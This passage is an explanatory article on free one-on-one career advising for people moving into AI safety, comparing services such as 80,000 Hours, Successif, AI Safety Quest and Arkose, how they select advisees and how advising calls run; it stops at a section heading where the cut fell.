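# One-on-one career advising for people entering AI safety

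## The services and whom they serve

Career advising in AI safety is free, one-on-one advice for people who want to help reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. A number of mostly small organisations and a few individuals offer it. AI safety here covers technical research, such as making AI systems do what their developers intend, and the policy, legal and operational jobs around that research. Most of the services grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. They are a form of field-building, which brings people, money and institutions into a field. Advisers may be paid or volunteers.

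### What an advising call is

An advising call is a video conversation about one person's career, usually 30 to 60 minutes long. The advisee typically fills in a form beforehand about their background and what they are trying to decide. If the service offers a call, the adviser and advisee discuss the situation and work out next steps. 80,000 Hours, the oldest of these services, takes applications on a page titled *Talk through what's happening in AI*, where it promises information on which roles are hard to fill, a second opinion on decisions such as leaving a job, and introductions. An introduction puts the advisee in direct contact with an employer, funder, researcher or possible collaborator.

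For most people, advising is a single conversation. Arkose, a service for machine-learning professionals that has since closed, held one call with 96% of the people it advised, and its calls averaged 37 minutes. Coaching runs over several sessions, in which the advisee sets goals and reports back. The two overlap, since Arkose also offered to check in later on goals that advisees set for themselves, and 114 people accepted.

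Newcomers often confuse advising with mentoring. A mentor is further along in the same kind of work and supports a less experienced person for some time. When AI Safety Support, an organisation for people entering the field, started a mentorship scheme in 2020, it asked mentees to be as specific as possible about what they wanted, for example by bringing a research project, and then looked for someone who knew more than they did. An adviser doesn't need to be matched this way, because the job is to know how the field is laid out and who works in it. Lons lists mentorship among the most frequent requests on the calls of AI Safety Quest, a volunteer service, so a fair number of people evidently come to an advising call hoping for mentoring. The services' own terms add to the confusion. In 2023 Successif, which advises mid-career and senior professionals, used "one-on-one mentoring" for a series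 of calls that mixed advising with coaching.

A training course teaches AI safety to many people at once from a fixed syllabus, while an hour-long advising call helps one person decide what to do. An adviser may recommend a course, and Arkose's advisers did some teaching themselves by introducing the catastrophic risks from AI on the call and suggesting papers close to the advisee's own research.

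A headhunter searches for candidates to fill an employer's vacancy, whereas an adviser helps a person decide what to do next, which may be to stay where they are. 80,000 Hours does both within one career services team. Even so, roughly half of the people eventually hired in its searches had never been in its candidate database, according to an advertisement it published in summer 2026.

80,000 Hours' advising has a different purpose from the university career guidance most readers will know. A university counsellor has little stake in which career a student picks. The donors behind 80,000 Hours pay for calls because they expect many advisees to do more good over a working life than they otherwise would have, and its advisers will discuss which of the world's problems an advisee should work on. It therefore publishes the share of advisees who report a plan change, meaning that they altered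 their career plans after the advice. In a testimonial chosen by 80,000 Hours, Jessica Almy, policy director at the Good Food Institute, writes that university counsellors tend to concentrate on job listings, networking and the CV, while her call dealt with the next 30 years of her career. Probably Good, a nonprofit with a wider remit, says in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with several career services, that it aims for careers that are good both for the person and for the world. These services are probably a poor fit for someone who wants neutral help with a job search.

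### Why newcomers ask for one

AI safety is a small, young field without the usual career markers. In 2020 AI Safety Support told people that a third-year doctoral student, or an independent researcher with a few publications, was senior enough to mentor others. The field has since grown a great deal but is still hard to navigate. Linsefors's *Lots of Links*, a directory last updated in December 2024, describes it as fast-growing and for that reason "a bit of a mess". People with useful skills often do not realise that they have them. Successif met people in jobs close to AI who had no machine-learning background and did not know that they could contribute to technical research or governance. Others knew, but lacked credentials, or feared a pay cut or a return to junior work. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that experienced people are the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations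 and management, jobs that outsiders rarely associate with AI safety. Demand for a conversation is easy to generate. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026) reports 27 inbound calls within twelve days of a single post, although its author took the booking calendar down after the first day.

The other reason is contacts. Many openings in the field become known through people who already work in it, and newcomers know few of them. Successif lists a lack of connections among the main obstacles its advisees face. Bryce, who helps run the directory site AISafety.com, got that role largely thanks to a call with 80,000 Hours. Zac Kenton, a research scientist at DeepMind, says introductions from 80,000 Hours played a big part in his internship at MILA, a research institute in Montreal. Both accounts come from people whom contacts helped, so they can't be used to estimate how many jobs the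 field fills by open application. They do fit what one commenter on Hepburn's *Shutting down AI Safety Support* (2023) observed, that a friendly person who explains how the field works matters most to people far from its inner circles, and that the need is less obvious inside them.

### How the services came about

80,000 Hours, the first of these services, began in Oxford in 2011 and was advising individuals well before AI safety had services of its own. Michelle Hutchinson later directed its advising team but did not take calls herself, as 80,000 Hours explained in an open question-and-answer session. In those years, people outside the organisation saw its advising as a service for young people, which Successif's founders gave as one reason for starting their own service.

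AI Safety Support was an early service specifically for people entering AI safety. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors put up a web page in May 2020 and registered an association in Australia that October. They had noticed that many people who wanted to work on AI safety lacked, as AI Safety Support put it in a funding appeal, the social and institutional support of people around them. Anyone new to the field could book a call with either founder, who offered only a better understanding of the career landscape. The coaching later served undergraduates looking for research positions, software engineers who wanted to move into the field and independent researchers applying for grants. It also covered particular decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school.

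Besides the calls, the two ran several other services. In June 2020 they began holding online Discussion Days, each with a talk and small-group conversation. By November these took place twice a month, at one time that suited the Americas and another that suited Asia and the Pacific. They also kept a shared calendar of other people's online events and sent out a newsletter. They helped grow the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created, with channels for finding study partners and comparing graduate-school applications, partly in the hope that students interested in safety would end up in the same programmes. Linsefors's list of links covered reading lists, courses, research groups and grants, and she still maintained it after the organisation had stopped.

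Two of the services had little to do with careers in the ordinary sense. The first was health coaching. From December 2021, AI Safety Support partnered with a health coach so that she could see more people working on AI safety, free of charge. In *Free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety*, Shay explains that a donation paid for the extra hours, that the sessions dealt with lifestyle and behaviour around health problems, and that she is not a doctor. The second service was fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. Some projects need a sponsor because, as Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* points out, some grantmakers fund only organisations with charitable status. Ashgro was Hepburn's next project. AI Safety Support stopped in July 2023, partly for lack of money, although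 the Australian charity of the same name went on supporting several other projects.

EA Pathfinder had by then existed for a year. It started in May 2022 for senior professionals and for mid-career ones, meaning people with several years of work experience (often five or more) who are changing field. It became Successif in 2023. At first AI was one interest among several. Successif published lessons that year based on 102 former advisees, of whom 44 had expressed an interest in global health and development and 38 in AI safety; applicants could name more than one cause. In *Join our AI program*, from late 2023, Successif reserved one-on-one sessions mainly for people in its new AI programme and offered the others peer support and group coaching. A later Successif post, *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, reported over 400 sessions with more than 200 professionals,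 or about two per person, whereas nearly everyone Arkose advised had one.

AI Safety Quest took on several of AI Safety Support's duties in 2023, using volunteers. It offers advising through "navigation calls". It also holds "Quest Parties", where people form or join a team to study or work together, and "Tavern Time", a virtual drop-in office hour. Linsefors's directory refers newcomers who feel overwhelmed to AI Safety Quest.

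Arkose began its calls in December 2023 for a much narrower audience: professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers and engineers with machine-learning experience who were fairly new to safety. In *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Arkose's founder wrote that calls with both Arkose and 80,000 Hours would make sense for many people, and that Arkose differed in focusing on mid-career people moving into technical research. Arkose had advised 311 professionals by June 2025 and then closed for lack of funding.

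Probably Good is the latest service to return, having reopened its calls in 2025 after a break. It first offered them alongside a redesigned website and welcomed people with little or no connection to effective altruism. Probably Good thanked 80,000 Hours for input that shaped the new programme, which suggests that the older service saw it as a complement. Probably Good had roughly doubled its capacity by November 2025, according to its *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025).

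### The services in late 2026

The closest thing to a register is AISafety.com's *Advisors*, last updated on 16 March 2026. It has 22 entries. Of the 19 marked as active, 15 offer career advice and four deal with matters such as grant administration, legal compliance or team cohesion. Some entries are individuals, because anyone in the AI safety community who wants to give calls can register through a form. Users can submit corrections through a separate form. Such directories go out of date quickly. Linsefors's list correctly included Arkose as a source of career coaching in December 2024, but that version doesn't mention that the service has since closed.

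The table therefore dates each status. For the first four services, it draws on both their own pages and *Advisors*. For the rows from High Impact Professionals to Safe AI Germany, the March 2026 status comes only from *Advisors*. A dash means that *Advisors* does not name a funder.

| Service | Audience | Format | Price | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People who could make a difference soon, chiefly on AI risk; often 5+ years' experience | Usually one video call, sometimes with follow-up | Free | Donors | Taking applications, late 2026 |
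| Probably Good | All career stages, several causes | Video call; workshops for groups | Free | The organisation, a nonprofit | Expanded in November 2025; active in March 2026 |
| Successif | Experienced professionals moving into AI risk reduction | Series of one-on-one sessions; training | Free | Donors | Hiring in February 2026; active in March 2026 |
| AI Safety Quest | Anyone new to AI safety | Navigation call; group sessions; office hours | Free | Small donations; volunteers give their time | Offering calls, late 2026 |
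| High Impact Professionals | Experienced professionals, any cause | Accelerator programme with one-on-ones | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
| Consultants for Impact | Consultants | One-on-one calls | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
| Effective Thesis | Students planning a thesis and a career | Individual support | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
| Magnify Mentoring | People from underrepresented backgrounds | Series of one-on-ones with a mentor | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
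| Impact Academy | Experienced professionals moving into AI safety | Programme with coaching and introductions | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
| Safe AI Germany | Mid-career and senior professionals in Germany | One-on-one strategy advice | Free | – | Active in March 2026 |
| Arkose | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | Call of 30–45 minutes; check-ins | Free | Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker | Closed; last calls in June 2025 |
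| AI Safety Support | Students, early-career and transitioning researchers | Calls, events, health coaching and more | Free | Grants and donations | Stopped in July 2023 |

Experienced professionals now have the widest choice of services, the reverse of 2022. Successif started because it found too little support for mid-career professionals. Four years later, 80,000 Hours concentrates on people who can contribute soon, and tells them that they need no background in AI. It still speaks with students, but students and graduates in their first jobs are a better fit for Probably Good or AI Safety Quest, or for Effective Thesis if their immediate problem is a dissertation. Probably Good has sought such people. When the organiser of a University of Chicago group asked whether it could take the 13 or so participants who finished an introductory course there each quarter, it encouraged all of them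 to apply.

Machine-learning researchers who have not yet thought much about safety are less well served than in 2024. They can apply to 80,000 Hours or Successif like anyone else, but they have to take the initiative, and 80,000 Hours prefers applicants who already know something of its ideas. Arkose, which has since closed, contacted them first. Of its 311 calls, 179 came from emails to researchers with papers at the field's main conferences. One commenter on its closing notice knew of no other organisation that filled this role, and no entry in *Advisors* describes a service built on such outreach.

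Some services suit people in a particular place or profession. Safe AI Germany gives advice informed by local knowledge, which matters to people who cannot move to London or San Francisco. *Advisors* also lists Impactful Government Careers, for people who work in the British civil service or want to join it. The Center on Long-Term Risk advises people concerned about the prospect of suffering on an astronomical scale, a specialised topic that few other services cover. High Impact Professionals does not favour any one cause. In 2023 it also ran a directory of more than 750 professionals from which over 100 organisations recruited, so someone who joined might hear from an employer without having an advising call.

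## How advisees are selected

In *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* (Hoskin, September 2023), a thread for questions from the public, the team said that advisers spent an average of 2.25 hours on each advisee, including preparation, the call, notes, research on new questions, introductions and follow-up emails. A full-time adviser held about 400 calls a year. 80,000 Hours listed five advisers in November 2026, so together they can hold about 2,000 calls a year if they all advise full time at the 2023 rate.

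Services choose whom to advise in three ways. 80,000 Hours and Successif ask people to apply and turn some of them down. AI Safety Quest appears to talk to nearly anyone who asks. Arkose, until it closed in 2025, looked for suitable researchers and invited them.

### The case for screening

Screening makes sense if a call is worth much more to some people than to others and a short form can identify the people who would benefit most. Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising* condenses a December 2019 interview for other people who give career advice. In the interview, Michelle Hutchinson, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, explained which calls she found less valuable. Some applicants may go on to do excellent work, but an adviser has little to tell them. Others want to enter an area where the adviser doesn't know what it takes to do well and can't compare it with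 the alternatives. 80,000 Hours spoke to this second group only if it had a particularly strong reason, such as a guess that the area (security, for example) might matter a great deal.

A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had used a more formal scheme. According to the notes to its 2018 review, it marked roughly the top fifth of applicants as "tier 1", based on their chances of entering one of the careers it most wanted to fill, their focus on social impact, and how much advisers could help them. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied a quantitative subject at one of the top 20 universities and become interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours' articles. Another might be a doctor considering leaving medicine for public health.

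This scheme combines the good a person could do with the difference a call would make, and critics of 80,000 Hours think the first gets too much weight at the expense of the second. They argue that graduates of leading universities already have guidance and contacts and would mostly have found their way without a call, while someone from a less well-known university may have nobody else to ask. 80,000 Hours replies that its advisers offer guidance and introductions, so choosing the people they can help should favour those who lack them. It adds that its testimonials describe the positions people held a year or two after their calls, which makes advisees look better placed than they were when they applied.

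The disagreement is about whether a reviewer can tell from a few answers that an applicant lacks contacts. 80,000 Hours admits that it notices mistaken acceptances more easily than mistaken refusals, because an adviser finds out within the hour that a call wasn't much use but seldom hears what became of someone the service refused. To counter this, it has at times varied whom it accepts to see how useful its advisers can be to different groups.

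### Applying to 80,000 Hours

The application takes about ten minutes. Applicants explain where they are in their career and what they want to discuss. They don't need a career plan, and a couple of paragraphs on their current thinking is enough, even if it is full of uncertainties. Hutchinson said in the 2019 interview that people fairly regularly told the team they had found answering its questions useful in itself, so applying can be of some use even to people who are turned down.

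80,000 Hours publishes five criteria. Applicants should:

- count doing good among the chief aims of their working life;
- reason analytically about impact and about which career to choose;
- already know something of the principles in its career guide;
- want to work on the problems it considers most pressing, above all the risks from AI;
- be able to do very well in a demanding career.

80,000 Hours also says its advising is most helpful to people who are serious about welfare over the long term and open to the possibility of rapid AI progress in the near future. The criteria are therefore partly about applicants' beliefs. Someone who wants to work on AI safety but thinks dramatic progress is decades away meets most of the criteria and fails one, and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much that one counts. Ability is the hardest of the five to judge from a short form, and applicants who undersell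 themselves are at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that gender, race and socioeconomic background affect how willing people are to mention their achievements. It encourages people from underrepresented backgrounds to apply, but doesn't describe any adjustment for this when it reviews applications.

Of the selection criteria, applicants have the most control over their familiarity with 80,000 Hours' ideas. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests applying after doing at least one of the following and finding that the ideas resonated: reading its career guide, listening to its ten-part podcast introduction to effective altruism, reading a book such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, or taking an introductory programme. The August 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* has a longer list, which includes writing on transformative AI such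 as *AI 2027*, books on AI by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian, and the work of the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer. 80,000 Hours writes there that it is much more likely to accept people who explore these resources.

This is a correlation with two possible explanations. Reading may improve an application, because people who have read more can say more clearly what they are unsure about. Or people who read such books may already share the outlook that the criteria describe, in which case a week of hurried reading would change little. Both are probably true to some extent. The reading is worth doing for its own sake, and some of it is free.

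Interest in AI matters more than the list of criteria suggests. 80,000 Hours has said that it applies a higher bar to applicants who are not mainly interested in working on AI, although it still talks to people considering its other top problems, such as animal welfare. This is in slight tension with its advice that people who don't yet know which problem to work on should apply anyway, since talking that question through is among the most helpful things its advisers do. Undecided applicants who are seriously considering AI would presumably do best to say so.

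### The automated review

An automated system now makes the initial assessment of each application. 80,000 Hours says it developed the system's criteria from over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 advising calls. If 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the system's decision matches what a staff member would decide, it may apply that decision without further human review. In many cases staff look at the application afterwards. Staff also periodically check that the automatic decisions still agree with their own and that the system made them fairly, using complete information. Anyone with doubts about a decision can email to ask for a re-review.

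In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* said an "AI system" reviewed applications, but also told rejected applicants that "we read every application individually". Both statements could be true only if "we" included the software. The second was left over from the years when people reviewed applications by hand. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had removed it and changed "AI system" to "automated system". The new wording is more accurate about the human part of the process but vaguer about the software.

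As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people apply and that staff would accept 200 of them if they read every form. The system decides 600 applications alone and matches staff decisions on 98% of these, so it makes 12 errors. Staff decide the other 400 as they would have anyway. If all 12 errors are wrong rejections, the service loses 12 of its 200 good applicants, or 6%. The 98% figure looks better than this because most applications in the example are rejected, and even a system that rejected everybody would match staff decisions on 80% of the 1,000. If all 12 errors are wrong acceptances, no good applicant loses a call, but advisers spend 27 hours on 12 unnecessary calls, at 2.25 hours each.

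These wrong rejections have to be weighed against the staff time the system saves. If a staff member needs five minutes to judge a form (another invented number), the system saves 50 hours on 600 forms, enough to advise 22 more people. If a form takes two minutes, it saves 20 hours, enough for fewer than nine. A service that wrongly rejects 12 people loses more places than it gains if judging a form takes less than about 2.7 minutes. Even above that point, an additional advisee doesn't quite make up for a wrongly rejected one, because the additional advisees are people staff would have ranked just below the cutoff.

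80,000 Hours does not give figures such as the share of applications the system decides alone or how often it agrees with staff. It also does not say whether the unreviewed decisions include acceptances or only refusals. This makes it hard for outsiders to assess its claim that "rigorous testing" supports the system.

Agreement with staff is also an imperfect target. 80,000 Hours says its staff make mistakes, and it once turned down someone who later led its advising team. A system that imitates past decisions will repeat any consistent errors in them, as well as decisions made for a different purpose. 80,000 Hours cited the same 20,000 applications and 6,000 calls in November 2025 and November 2026, although it changed the kind of person it was looking for in between. The periodic checks should catch this if staff do them often enough and compare the system with their current judgement.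 Applicants with unusual backgrounds have the most reason to use the re-review, because the past applications used to build the system include few like theirs. 80,000 Hours doesn't say whether it tells people that no human read their form, so it makes sense to ask.

### A preference for experience

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' advising page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, set no experience threshold. By late November it had added a soft one. The table compares the page on three dates.

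| | November 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | No threshold | No threshold | Often at least 5 years of work, "but not always" |
| Main emphasis | Changing careers, starting out or already on a path | Any stage | People able to make a big difference soon |
| Reviewer | "AI system", then staff in many cases | "Automated system", then staff in many cases | Same as September |
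| Reading beforehand | Recommended | Makes acceptance "much more likely" | Recommended |
| Usual reply | About two weeks | About two weeks | About two to three weeks |
| Answer for students | Welcomes them | Same answer | Same answer |

The November 2026 version focuses on people who can contribute soon, "whether through the role they already have" or through experience they could bring to a new one. This wording doesn't rule out younger applicants, such as a junior official who has little experience but already works on AI policy and may be in a position to act. 80,000 Hours also changed its answer for people with established careers. In September it said that it spoke with mid- and late-career people too. In November it said that many of the people it speaks with have worked for ten years or more.

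80,000 Hours didn't change the wording of its answer for students in the revision. It still says that it speaks with students and can help them choose subjects, find things to do in their vacations and meet people. The five criteria didn't change either, so the new preference is an addition to them, and students now have to compete with people who fit it better. A student who reads only the answer for students will therefore be too hopeful. A later section covers choosing among services.

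The change reverses a long-standing practice. 80,000 Hours aimed its work at "talented graduates aged 20-40" in 2018. At the end of 2021 it was encouraging applications from everyone, and its advisers sometimes spoke with secondary-school pupils. In a 2023 post on what to expect from a call, it still said that it could best help people early or midway in their careers, often between 20 and 40.

80,000 Hours probably turned toward older advisees because of its reasoning about when powerful AI will arrive. In Hoskin's 2023 thread, a colleague who led work on the website wrote that, other things being equal, confidence that AI will transform society very soon would favour older audiences. Someone who needs a doctorate first may arrive too late, whereas an experienced lawyer or manager can start within months. This argument depends on the forecast. If the critical period is 15 years away, today's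 students will have had time to become senior, and each will have more working years left than a 45-year-old. A service that stops advising students will also have fewer experienced people to call on later, although 80,000 Hours can leave some of the younger applicants to Probably Good and others.

### Acceptance rates and refusals

The last acceptance rate that 80,000 Hours appears to have published dates from the end of 2021, when it spoke with "about half the people who apply" and held more than 750 calls that year. That rate is too old to use as a forecast, because 80,000 Hours has since automated the first review, raised the bar for people whose main interest is not AI, and begun to prefer experienced applicants. The totals behind the automated system, 6,000 calls and 20,000 applications, suggest a rate nearer 30% over the years. But some people had more than one call, and the 20,000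 may not include every application, so this is only an indication that half was on the high side.

Demand for advising used to exceed supply by much more than it does now. 80,000 Hours closed applications for most of 2018 and kept a waiting list, which over 3,800 people joined. It invited 2,098 of them to apply, and roughly 480 (23%) did. It rated 16% of these applications, fewer than 80, as tier 1. Applicants are clearly better off now that applications are open all year and answered within three weeks. Those with an urgent decision can say so in the application and also send an email.

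When 80,000 Hours turns people down, it often suggests someone else to talk to or sends resources that fit what they are working on, sometimes a book. It recommends its career guide, a planning template and a decision tool to anyone who can't wait or isn't accepted, and offers them an AI advisor that needs no application. Rejected applicants may apply again, particularly if their circumstances change. In 2023 the advice was that nobody would mind a new application after six months.

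Applicants are refused for various reasons and usually can't tell which applied to them. The decision can depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable vacancy that month. First-year undergraduates may get more from the career guide than from half an hour of conversation. Under the 2023 post, a university teacher who had just been rejected asked whether it was because they were "a lost cause" or because they seemed to need no help. Either was possible under the published criteria, and the two reasons have opposite implications for what to do next. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that a refusal does not mean it expects them to have little impact. That is fair, given how little information it has, but the teacher still couldn't learn from it which reason applied.

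Rejection can harm applicants. Critics have pointed out that people often find 80,000 Hours when they are unhappy with their job or studies, and that they easily take a rejection as a judgement on their worth. Members of the team have agreed that this happens, especially to young people who have had few rejections before. While staff still reviewed applications by hand, they spent a significant part of one year looking for a model that would do as much good without inviting and then rejecting so many applications, but they didn't find one. Critics suggested a lottery, a small donation as an entry fee, or a pool of volunteers to talk to rejected applicants. AI Safety Quest, which 80,000 Hours does not run, has since begun offering something like the volunteer pool.

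### Successif's choice of AI and its scorecard

In autumn 2023, Successif reserved most of its one-on-one sessions for its AI programme. It said that the number of career services for mid-career people had grown, so others could take on its general applicants, and that its own team was particularly well placed to advise on moves into AI work. It allowed some exceptions and said it might refer other applicants elsewhere.

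Successif made this choice three years before 80,000 Hours adopted its preference for experience. It reasoned that if the dangers from AI could arrive soon, the field needed people who were ready to work without years of further study. It expected mid-career professionals to be better at managing others and to have useful networks. They could also mentor less experienced people, and the field had too little mentoring. Most of this is plausible, but Successif gave no figures on how its earlier advisees had fared by cause or by age.

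Successif also selects for motive. It researched which jobs could most reduce the risks from AI, but published only part of the resulting database because it did not want to help people who were indifferent to impact get those jobs. The same reasoning applies to advising, where a call with a candidate who only wants a well-paid AI job could displace someone who cares about safety.

By February 2026, Successif planned to have a person score applications. Its advertisement, *Application Scorer*, offered a contractor 30 US dollars an hour for two to three hours of work a week. The scorer would use a weighted rubric to rate each profile on several dimensions, note any "dealbreakers", settle borderline cases with colleagues by message, and recommend an advising track. Candidates did not have to be experts, and a course in AI safety or some reading in the area would be enough background. Successif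 wanted someone who could assess "potential, not just credentials", and named consistency between raters as a measure of success.

A rubric and an automated system both try to make judgements repeatable. The main difference for applicants is that at Successif a human reads each form, with some freedom to infer what the applicant hasn't stated. If a form takes ten minutes, which is a guess, two to three hours of review a week would cover 12 to 18 applications, too few for automation to help much. Successif has said that it admitted a high share of applicants after expanding its capacity, but it gave no figure or firm date. Its applicants are already self-selected to some extent, because it advises only experienced professionals who want to move into AI risk work.

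### Taking nearly everyone

AI Safety Quest seems to come closest to accepting everyone. In autumn 2025 it advertised for volunteer advisers to hold 30-minute calls with enthusiasts "at various experience levels". The advertisement describes no screening, but it does not promise to accept everyone. *Advisors*, the March 2026 directory, is weak further evidence, because it includes a warning that 80,000 Hours does not accept all applications and has no such warning for AI Safety Quest.

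One argument for accepting everyone is that an application form shows little about newcomers, who have no record in the field and may not know which of their skills matter. Accepting everyone also avoids wrongly rejecting people, discouraging them with a refusal, and spending time on reviewing applications. The advisers are volunteers and each call lasts half an hour, so little is lost if a call turns out to be pointless.

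Demand can outgrow AI Safety Quest's capacity to advise everyone who asks. It asked each volunteer for at least one to four calls a week and hoped to recruit two people by the end of October 2025. Two such volunteers would add two to eight calls a week, or roughly 100 to 400 a year. The upper end is about as many as one full-time adviser at 80,000 Hours takes. If a popular video sent it several thousand people, AI Safety Quest would have to choose among them or introduce a waiting list, which would select for people willing to wait.

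Probably Good falls between services open to everyone and those that screen applicants. People apply, but it welcomes every career stage and a range of causes, and it expects some applicants to bring a specific plan for comment and others to be only beginning to think about impact. At the 2025 relaunch, it offered to take whole student groups, though it said this would depend over time on how many people applied. It asked group organisers to get in touch so that it could arrange suitable advising or a workshop. When asked whether people should go to Probably Good or 80,000 Hours, it recommended applying to both.

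### Inviting people who have not applied

Screening and open calls both depend on people coming forward, and many suitable people don't. 80,000 Hours once interviewed people who seemed a good fit for its advising and knew about it, but had never applied. According to Hutchinson, who had the findings second-hand, some believed the service was only for people headed for very impressive jobs. They were mostly underconfident, and the belief was typically wrong. Others, when pressed, had no good reason. If even people who already read 80,000 Hours don't apply, researchers who have barely thought about AI safety are less likely still to do so.

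Arkose kept a database of machine-learning professionals and each week invited 200 to 500 of them to book a call. The overall response rate was 2.3%, or roughly 5 to 12 replies a week. For the emails to conference authors, it started from papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and picked the people most likely to benefit. At a 2.3% response rate, the 179 resulting calls would have required about 7,800 invitations even if every reply led to a call.

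In 2018, 23% of the people on 80,000 Hours' waiting list applied when invited, ten times the response rate to Arkose's emails, but they had already asked for advice. A low response rate isn't a failure in itself, because an email takes almost no effort to send and the filtering happens before anyone has to be turned down. Inviting people also gave Arkose control over who was on the call. Accepted papers are public evidence of technical ability, whereas a ten-minute form relies on applicants' own claims. Papers don't show motivation, so Arkose judged that by whether invitees replied and by the conversation itself.

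Besides sending invitations, Arkose let people request a call themselves, and others could refer someone through a form. It was strict about its audience, though. Gates, who ran Arkose at the start, thought it might later widen its scope but would probably stay focused on mid-career people.

A clumsy outreach email may leave a senior researcher less interested in AI safety than before, and a service that sends hundreds a week can repeat the mistake many times. The other selection methods mostly avoid this risk. Arkose thought the risk might be one reason funders had declined to support it, but most of them had given no feedback, so it could only guess. It still favoured others trying direct outreach and offered to talk to anyone considering it.

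## What happens in advising sessions

After accepting an application, 80,000 Hours sends a booking link, and the advisee chooses an adviser. In a 2023 post for 80,000 Hours, Abigail Hoskin, then one of its advisers, set out the session's questions in their usual order. Michelle Hutchinson explained much of the reasoning behind that order in a 2019 interview.

### Preparing for the call

An advisee first spends about an hour filling in a preparation document about what they count as a positive impact, which areas they want to work in and which careers appeal to them. 80,000 Hours says people consistently name this as one of the most valuable parts of advising, and lets anyone copy the document and fill it in without applying. In 2019 the questions covered what people thought they were naturally best at and where they were most uncertain. In the interview that Vaidehi condensed, Hutchinson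 said that it made a huge difference when someone had thought these things through beforehand, and that it was still hard to help people who hadn't quite realised they had something to discuss.

The document is both an exercise for the advisee and a briefing for the adviser. These uses can conflict, because a question can improve the exercise while giving the adviser more to read. In 2019 the team considered asking advisees for a "Plan Z", something they could do if everything else failed. Hutchinson's example was moving back in with one's parents and working in the local library. She thought everyone should have such a plan, though an adviser would rarely need to discuss it on a call.

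Advisers have a few pages to go on at most, and often less because some people spend little time on the document, as a former manager of the advising team acknowledged in Hoskin's question-and-answer thread. A 45-minute call would take up a third of the 2.25 hours that an adviser spent on each advisee in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for new advisers, lists a workload of 10 to 12 calls a week. At the 2023 rate, these would take 22.5 to 27 hours, leaving about two days a week for following the field and getting to know people in it.

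Some people put off applying because they want a better plan first. One reader of the 2023 post had delayed for months, then applied the same night a friend pointed out that accepted applicants receive material to help them prepare. 80,000 Hours advises against waiting, because a change of direction is worth more if it comes early.

### The opening questions

With people early in their careers, the adviser starts by asking about their current situation and what they would probably do without advice. An adviser who skips this might spend half the call recommending something the advisee was going to do anyway. The adviser also uses the opening to fill gaps in the preparation document. The former manager in Hoskin's thread trained advisers to ask good questions at the start, check their understanding with the advisee and quickly reach one that was good enough to work with. Robert Wiblin, who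 had also advised at 80,000 Hours, recalled in Vaidehi's excerpts that this was hard to do in half an hour or an hour. Finding out what someone enjoyed, what they were good at and which options they really had took much of the call, and he could still have missed something important.

The adviser then asks the advisee to set their skills and experience aside and think about what the world needs. They discuss how the advisee chooses between problems, what counts as a problem, and what the advisee values. They return to skills only afterwards, when they ask which of these problems the advisee could make progress on.

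Hutchinson chose this order because she wanted people to rank their options by impact first and consider their own suitability second. She thought some jobs did a hundred times more good than others, but she found that people usually collected jobs that do at least some good and then picked the one that appealed most. When she asked, they often agreed that one area mattered far more than another, but they weren't used to letting the difference affect their choice. The questions also bring out contradictions. Some advisees told her they cared little about people in the distant future and a lot about climate change, and then realized that they cared about the climate largely for the sake of future people.

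This works if advisees can judge impact reasonably well. If they can't, they end up ranking guesses, whereas most people have at least some evidence about what they are good at and enjoy. It also takes time, and some people find it too abstract. People already committed to AI safety have little need of it, and 80,000 Hours may instead ask them about their theory of change, meaning how their work would bring about the result they want. More calls presumably start with that question now that 80,000 Hours looks for experienced people interested in AI. According to its 2026 advising page, people with established careers can come with a single specific question.

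### Reviewing the options

The adviser separates long-term paths from immediate decisions. For the long term, the two discuss the kinds of work the advisee could see themselves doing, the skills it would take and how to test whether it suits them. For an immediate decision, such as a choice between two job offers, the adviser can help with both the answer and how to think about it.

Hutchinson generally tried to add to the list of careers people had in mind. She might tell a doctor who was considering public health about biosecurity, which covers protection against pandemics and biological weapons. Successful entrepreneurs often assumed that doing good meant founding something, so she talked to them about jobs at existing organisations. Adding options disappointed people who had hoped to narrow their choices, but she thought people find it easier to drop options than to think of new ones,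 and that a choice about the next 40 years deserves a full list. With people who could go in many directions, a long list left only a couple of minutes for each option, enough to suggest a next step and little more.

Sometimes a detail about the daily work settles an advisee's choice. One of Hutchinson's advisees was very good at mathematics and planned to study economics so that he could research which global problems deserve priority. When they discussed what economists in that field do all day, both saw that it had little in common with the pure mathematics he enjoyed, so technical AI safety looked like a better thing to try first. He already knew about both options, but he had been comparing them by their general appeal.

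An adviser took a similar approach in writing in the July 2025 *AMA*. A software engineer with ten years' experience, who described himself as introverted and anxious, asked whether any meaningful job would suit him or whether he should stay in industry and donate. The adviser, from Successif, named four areas with plenty of solitary work, including technical safety research and backend systems for nonprofits. He suggested using job interviews to learn about remote work and communication habits, and to rule out employers the engineer couldn't cope with for long. Then he asked which parts of the engineer's current work gave him energy and what small test he could run that week or month. On a call, those questions would have come first, and the answers would probably have shortened the list of areas.

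### Challenging assumptions

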